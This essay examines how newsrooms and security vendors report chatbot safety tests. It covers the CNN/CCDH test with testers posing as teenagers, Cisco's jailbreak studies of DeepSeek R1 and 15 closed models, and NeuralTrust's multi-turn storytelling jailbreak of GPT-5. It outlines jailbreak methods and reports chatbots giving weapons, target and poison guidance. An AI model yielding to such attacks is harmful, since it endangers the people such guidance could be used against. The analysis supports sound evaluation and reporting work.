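The Wall Street Journal's report in July 2026 was based largely on real conversations and internal information from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

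This is evidence of what real people asked for and received, which an outside test can't provide. It doesn't give a failure rate, because "some" of "hundreds" could mean five people or most of them. The employees' assessment also depends on the rubric, because an answer could meet the standard "a high-school student could follow it" but not "it would work", or vice versa.

The Journal also reported a test by the technology company Cisco. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives attack success rates ranging from 8% to 88% across 15 models. The headline uses the 88% figure, and the article concludes that five turns of conversation are enough to "crack the guardrails". But 92% of the attacks on the most resistant model failed. The article doesn't list each model's rate, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot they use was near the top or the bottom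 of the range.

A claim that a failure is possible is easier to pass on accurately. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. One well-documented conversation with each chatbot could support that claim, but it could not show which of the four was worst.

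### Ten chatbots and two invented teenagers

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of 10 consumer chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland, according to AFP's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's story, describes four questions per conversation. The boy first seemed disturbed, then asked about past violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. Eight of the chatbots gave guidance more than half the time in the last two stages.

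Other outlets reported the size of the test. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* gives 18 scenarios and dates the test to November and December 2025. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* adds that the testers tried each combination twice and collected 720 outputs. These figures fit together if the testers scored only the two requests for help in each conversation:

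18 scenarios × 10 chatbots × 2 runs × 2 answers = 720

Each chatbot therefore gave 72 scored answers, four for each scenario, which explains how two outlets could describe the same result differently. The Indian Express reports that Meta AI and Perplexity helped in all 18 scenarios, while AFP reports that they helped in most responses. If a scenario counts whenever at least one of its four answers was helpful, a chatbot could be counted as helping in all 18 scenarios when only 25% of its answers were helpful.

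A chatbot that helped 45% or 55% of the time could also cross the dividing line at half of all answers if CNN ran the test again, though chatbots that helped nearly every time are clearly above it. If a chatbot helped in exactly 36 of 72 answers, the 95% confidence interval would be about 39% to 61%. That interval treats the answers as independent, but answers within one scenario probably resemble each other. If all four answers in each scenario always matched, the 72 answers would be worth only 18 independent ones, and the interval would be about 29% to 71%.

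The test also supports naming products as well as models. Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning a product built on the same technology. Yet My AI refused in more than half of its answers and ChatGPT didn't, a difference that a story about "OpenAI's model" would have hidden. If Gizmodo's description is right, Snapchat's additions or a different model version may explain the difference.

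Google objected that the testers had used a model that no longer powered Gemini. The objection is reasonable, because the test ended about three months before publication. Google then said its current model had responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of prompts in an internal review. AFP quotes no number, model name or rule for what counted as appropriate. A company that disputes a test should have to give the same basic facts as the tester, and reporters can ask for them before printing the reply.

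The two sides also seem to have used different standards. According to Antena 3, Character.AI gave the addresses of Senator Chuck Schumer's offices to a boy who wanted to make the senator "pay for his crimes". The addresses are public, so an answer like this might pass Google's standard, which was whether the chatbot gave "actionable" information that wasn't available in a library or on the open web. CCDH's chief executive said the chatbots should have refused the requests immediately and completely. Both standards are defensible, but they would produce very different failure rates from the same 720 answers.

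### The three investigations side by side

The table leaves out the Journal because its main evidence wasn't a test. The CNN column is based on other outlets' accounts, so "not checked" means CNN or CCDH may have published the information.

| Field | NBC News | The New York Times | CNN and CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Failures, rates and a comparison | Failures are possible | Failures, rates and a comparison |
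| Model or product | OpenAI models named; rivals' versions not given | Products named, apart from Relman's; versions not given | Products named; versions not checked |
| Access surface | Not given | Mostly not given | User accounts in the US and EU |
| Test dates | Not given | Mostly not given | November–December 2025 |
| Prompts | Method described, wording withheld | Topics described, details withheld | 18 scenarios, four questions each; full wording not checked |
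| Attempts | Given for GPT-5 and the two open models together | Not given | 720 scored answers |
| Sampling settings | Not given | Not given | Not checked |
| Counting rule | Not given | Experts' opinions, no tally | Guidance on weapons or targets; full rule not checked |
| Expert review | One expert, 10 answers | Seven experts | Not checked |
| Developer's response | Reported; date of first contact not given | Reported; date of first contact not given | Reported; date of first contact not checked |
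| Tester's interests | Not discussed | Lawsuit against OpenAI disclosed | CCDH identified as a non-profit watchdog |

The gaps matter most in the NBC News column, because that story reports rates and a comparison, which require more of these facts. The New York Times has gaps too, but it claims less. All three stories support the claim that chatbots can fail, whatever the missing facts are.

### Why the facts go missing

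Lack of space is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain everything. NBC News printed the number of attempts for three of its five models, and the other two would have needed only a few more words. Space is a better excuse for leaving out a full rubric or a list of settings, which would bore most readers. Even so, a basic account of a test can be short. The published facts about CNN's test fit into one paragraph:

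> We ran this test in November and December 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland. We took each of 10 chatbots through 18 scenarios twice. Each conversation had two messages to set the scene and two requests for help. We scored only the answers to the requests, 720 in total, or 72 per chatbot.

The chatbots' version labels and the counting rule might double its length.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the name of a pathogen, but not the number of attempts. NBC News reported that the jailbreak worked on o4-mini 93% of the time. An attacker who knew that would gain little from learning whether the reporters had made 14 attempts or 250, but the number matters to anyone judging how reliable the 93% is.

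Legal advice may explain some omissions, although neither NBC News nor The New York Times gives it as a reason. A lawyer might worry that describing the accounts and prompts would help a developer argue that the reporters broke its terms. OpenAI had already accused the Times of using deceptive prompts in their copyright case, but the Times still reported its jailbreak attempt, and CNN and CCDH openly described posing as children. Confidentiality agreements, as in Relman's case, restrict reporters more, because they can tell readers only that the agreement exists.

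The most convincing explanation is that nobody in the newsroom had a list of what to include. That would explain why a story gave exact counts for some models and only percentages for others. Neither NBC News nor The New York Times mentions following a written standard for AI tests, and the standards described earlier were written for other kinds of testers. News stories about opinion polls commonly give the sample size, dates and margin of error, because editors know to ask for them and the polling company has them ready. A newsroom that runs its own AI test is also doing the polling company's job, so it has to record the details itself. Specialists often fail to do this too, as Ghosh and colleagues found with benchmark results.

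A methods note linked from the story would deal with most of these problems. It has no word limit, can leave out dangerous details, and gives reporters a reason to collect the facts before they start. But it can't include a fact that nobody wrote down, such as the model label shown in the app on the day of the test.

Many readers will also never see the note. People learned about CNN's test from news agencies, technology sites and foreign broadcasters, each of which passed on different details, and an outlet that reprints a story may drop the link. The most important facts need to be in the sentence that other outlets are likely to copy. For CNN's test, it could read, "When testers posed as 13-year-olds in late 2025, eight of 10 chatbots each gave advice on weapons or targets in more than half of their 72 answers."

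## How security vendors report their tests

Security vendors should find it easier than newsrooms to record the details of a test, because they have skilled staff and software that can send thousands of requests. They also sell remedies for the faults they report. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025), from the security company NeuralTrust, describes getting past GPT-5's refusals and ends by recommending red teaming and an "AI gateway", a filter that sits between users and a model. Cisco recommended third-party guardrails after its January 2025 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In its blog post on a larger test in May 2026, Cisco said that the findings inform a product, Cisco AI Defense.

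A security vendor gains when a model looks weak. Its findings may still be true, but readers should check the choices that could raise the failure rate, such as hand-picked attacks or a grader that flags too many responses.

The advice to buy protection is a separate claim that needs its own test. The vendor would have to repeat the attacks with the filter switched on and count how many harmless requests it blocked. NeuralTrust and Cisco report no such comparison in these tests. SPLX tested the hardened prompt from its own product and published the result, even though GPT-5 scored two points lower overall with it than with the basic prompt.

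### What a statement of interests should contain

The Canadian post from the AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer, so that readers can decide whether they need further independent testing. Staufer and colleagues add selection, funding and incentives. A vendor that tests a model uninvited may have no client for the test, but it does have a product. Its statement should therefore cover:

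- what it sells, and whether that product addresses the reported flaw
- who chose the models and who paid for the test
- any paid work, partnership or early access involving the developers it tested or their rivals
- whether anyone outside the company reviewed the report.

"None" is an acceptable answer. When Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports, a report could get full marks for review by saying openly that there had been no review and explaining why. A vendor that tested ExampleChat could write:

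> We sell a filter meant to block attacks like these, but we did not test it here. We chose the models and paid for the test ourselves. One of the four developers gave us early access to a different model in March. Nobody outside the company reviewed this report.

A vendor's partnership with a model developer is usually harder for readers to spot than a sales pitch. Cisco says in its security guidance, *Shields up*, that it collaborates with Anthropic on the Mythos Preview model and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its May 2026 report compares models from both companies without mentioning either relationship. The arrangements may have started after the tests, and nothing in the report suggests that they affected the results. Still, a one-sentence disclosure would have let readers consider that possibility for themselves.

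### NeuralTrust's one success against GPT-5

NeuralTrust published its post on 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's launch. The post describes an attack in which the attacker plants an idea in harmless-looking text and then asks the model to keep developing a story around it, without ever making an openly harmful request. Jordà tested this by hand with a single goal, getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail. He reported a successful instance and called the results qualitative.

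The post supports the claim that this attack can work on the model it names, gpt-5-chat. NeuralTrust may have used the API alias gpt-5-chat-latest, but Jordà doesn't say how it accessed the model or which snapshot it tested, and he doesn't give any system prompt. He also doesn't say who judged the answer harmful. He sensibly redacted the instructions, so readers can't tell whether they went beyond what a search engine would turn up.

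The body of the post doesn't give the number of attempts or the sampling settings. Jordà could show that the attack is possible without either, but he also writes that a story with little open intent "increased the likelihood" of progress, and that stories about urgency and survival worked best. Those comparisons need counts for each version of the attack. He concludes that filters based on keywords or intent are insufficient, but doesn't say which filters, if any, were used with gpt-5-chat.

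Jordà doesn't mention contacting OpenAI. Even if NeuralTrust reported the flaw as soon as it found it, OpenAI would have had about a day to respond before publication.

Most of the headlines stayed close to what the test supports. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* both report that somebody got past the safeguards, and one success is enough to support that claim. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), a machine-written summary in an incident database, makes the same claim.

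The more misleading accounts combined NeuralTrust's result with other findings:

- Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) gives the time since launch, which a reader could easily take as a measure of effort. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether the attack took ten minutes or most of the day.
- The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover GPT-5 Jailbreak and Zero-Click AI Agent Attacks* (2025) has a longer headline on its page that ends "Exposing Cloud and IoT Systems". NeuralTrust's test involved no cloud system or connected device.
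- UNU summarises the SPLX and NeuralTrust tests together and reports "high failure rates". Only SPLX had measured any rates.

### Cisco's 50 requests to DeepSeek R1

Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. They ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each at temperature 0 and reported an attack success rate of 100%. Drawing at random from a public set is a strength because it rules out picking the requests that work best and lets other testers use the same source.

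Readers could still misunderstand the 100%. Cisco defines its rate as the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak, but doesn't say how many attempts the algorithm could make at each request. DeepSeek R1 may have refused several versions of a request before one worked. Yet the summary says that the model "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which suggests that it never refused. Fortune (2025) was less accurate still, describing the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts when they were the goals for which the algorithm had to find jailbreaks.

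The comparison was also less stark than the headline figure. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's o1 scored 26% and the remaining models scored between 36% and 96%. With 50 requests, the gap between 96% and DeepSeek R1's 100% is two requests, which could easily be chance. The gap between o1 and R1 is 37 requests, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety mechanisms. The test can't show this, because the models differed in many other ways. In the comments, one reader asked how confident Cisco was. Others asked for detailed procedures to reproduce the test, and for the size of the model. Size matters because, as Cisco's post explains, developers can use distillation to make much smaller versions of a large model.

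### Cisco's 15 models and the 88% figure

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt after each answer. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

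The report gives model names such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but no dated snapshots or test dates. It does separate two modes of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The multi-turn success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% with reasoning switched on. Conley and Chang conclude that developers should document how settings such as temperature affect safety, but they don't report the temperature they used.

The May 2026 report says that its tests measured base models, not products with system prompts and content filters. This may not be true of all 15 models. In a post announcing Cisco's public leaderboard, which uses the same approach, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off. Readers of the report can't tell which models this affected, if any.

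The multi-turn tests covered 1,456 conversations with an average of about 4.8 attacks each, or roughly 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. Conley and Chang give the share of *attacks* that succeeded, but a company choosing a chatbot might want the share of *conversations* in which at least one attack succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% of 466 attacks is about 52 successes. If these were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 11% of conversations had at least one. If each was in a different conversation, 54% did.

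The same clustering affects the confidence intervals. For GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the attacks are treated as independent, but would be about 9 points if attacks in the same conversation always had the same outcome. With the wider margins, Grok's non-reasoning mode would still look much worse than most of the others, but there would be little basis for ranking the eight models between 7.89% and 16.20%.

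Cisco's team built the prompt set partly from attacks with high success rates, and Conley and Chang warn that the results therefore don't estimate how often failures happen in real use. They don't say which models those attacks had succeeded against. If those included any of the 15 models tested, the test would be harder on them than on the rest.

The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks also seem to cover different subjects, which complicates the report's main finding that single-prompt results don't predict multi-turn results. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold between the two tests, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% to 7.89%. Extra turns may explain the rise, but they are an odd explanation for the fall. To isolate the effect of extra turns, a tester would have to use the same requests in both tests.

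Conley and Chang used success labels already in Cisco's data. They say that agreement between graders and the mix of human and automatic review are "outside the scope" of the report. Leaving out these grading details is the report's most serious gap, especially for the models that did well. The judge in FAR.AI's leaderboard wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. At that error rate, false alarms alone could account for Claude Opus 4.5's entire 2.19% success rate for single-prompt attacks.

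**Disclosure.** The report doesn't mention telling any of the five developers about the attacks that worked.

The broadest claim in the press came from Cisco itself. Cisco tested only 15 closed frontier models, but its blog presents the result as describing the current state of such models. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) generalizes in the same way. The Next Web introduced its own error by applying the 88% figure to bioweapon queries and opening with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In Cisco's report, that figure is for multi-turn attacks on Grok's non-reasoning mode across all subjects, including attempts to extract a system prompt.

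Cisco's own leaderboard could give a buyer nearly the opposite impression. It averages a model's resistance to single prompts and to multi-turn attacks, and gives any score of 85% or more its top label, "Excellent". In the report, GPT-5.4 resisted 97.26% of the single prompts and 75.32% of the multi-turn attacks. The average is 86.3%, so the model would be labeled "Excellent" even though about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

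### Whether Cisco's reporting improved

| Field | Cisco, DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | NeuralTrust, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Cisco, 15 models (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Failure rate and comparison | A failure is possible | Failure rates and comparison |
| Model | Name only | gpt-5-chat | Names, with Grok's reasoning mode |
| Test dates | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| System prompt and safeguards | Not given | Not given | Described as base models |
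| Prompts | 50 drawn at random from a public set | Excerpts from one conversation | Private set; selection described |
| Attempts | 50 requests; tries at each not given | Not given | Given |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Not given | Not given |
| Grading | Automatic, with human checks; no error rate | Not given | Existing labels; validation left out |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Not given | 95% margins for each model |
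| Developer told | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Interests | Product named; no statement | Remedy recommended; no statement | Product named in the blog; ties to developers not mentioned |

Cisco's 2026 report gives far more detail than its earlier post on numbers, uncertainty and how the team chose the prompts. It also has separate sections for limitations and key takeaways, which one commenter had asked Cisco to add in 2025. But it omits the temperature, which the earlier post gave, and gives less detail about human checks on the grading. Cisco also moved from a public set of requests to a private one, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test even approximately.

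None of the three reports cites a published standard for reporting evaluations or mentions a flaw-report form. Cisco had none of the eight proposals to cite in January 2025, but by May 2026 it had several, including NIST's draft, which had been out for four months. Conley and Chang cite NIST's broader guidance on AI risk and point out that it doesn't specify how to test against multi-turn attacks. They propose that a report give single-prompt and multi-turn results together, break down the multi-turn results by type of attack, and mark any figure that rests on few attempts. These would be useful additions to a minimum report, but they don't cover the snapshot, the grader's accuracy or contact with developers.

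### What vendors have reason to keep secret

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their attacks private, because a large attack set takes time to build and competitors could copy it. The AAIMES Network post warns that publishing only part of a set may not protect the rest, because developers could use that part to generate similar training data.

Protecting customers is another good reason to withhold attack details. A vendor's customers may run products on the models it has broken, and a published attack would put them at risk until someone fixed the flaw. Jordà says he deliberately left out operational details.

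Both arguments justify withholding prompts, full transcripts and perhaps the attack software, but not the facts missing from the table above, such as test dates and the grader's error rate. A competitor couldn't use those facts to rebuild Cisco's attack set. Cisco has published success rates for each broad type of attack while keeping the prompts private. NeuralTrust printed several of the messages that led to its success but not the number of tries, even though the messages are more useful to an imitator.

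A vendor concerned about customers' safety should also tell the developer before it publishes, since a fix protects even customers who never read the vendor's blog. Publishing the date of that message would not help an attacker.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the grader check, at least in a small test. Cisco says its whole assessment of DeepSeek R1 cost less than $50. Two people could have read the 50 answers counted as successful attacks in a day or two and published how many they agreed were harmful.
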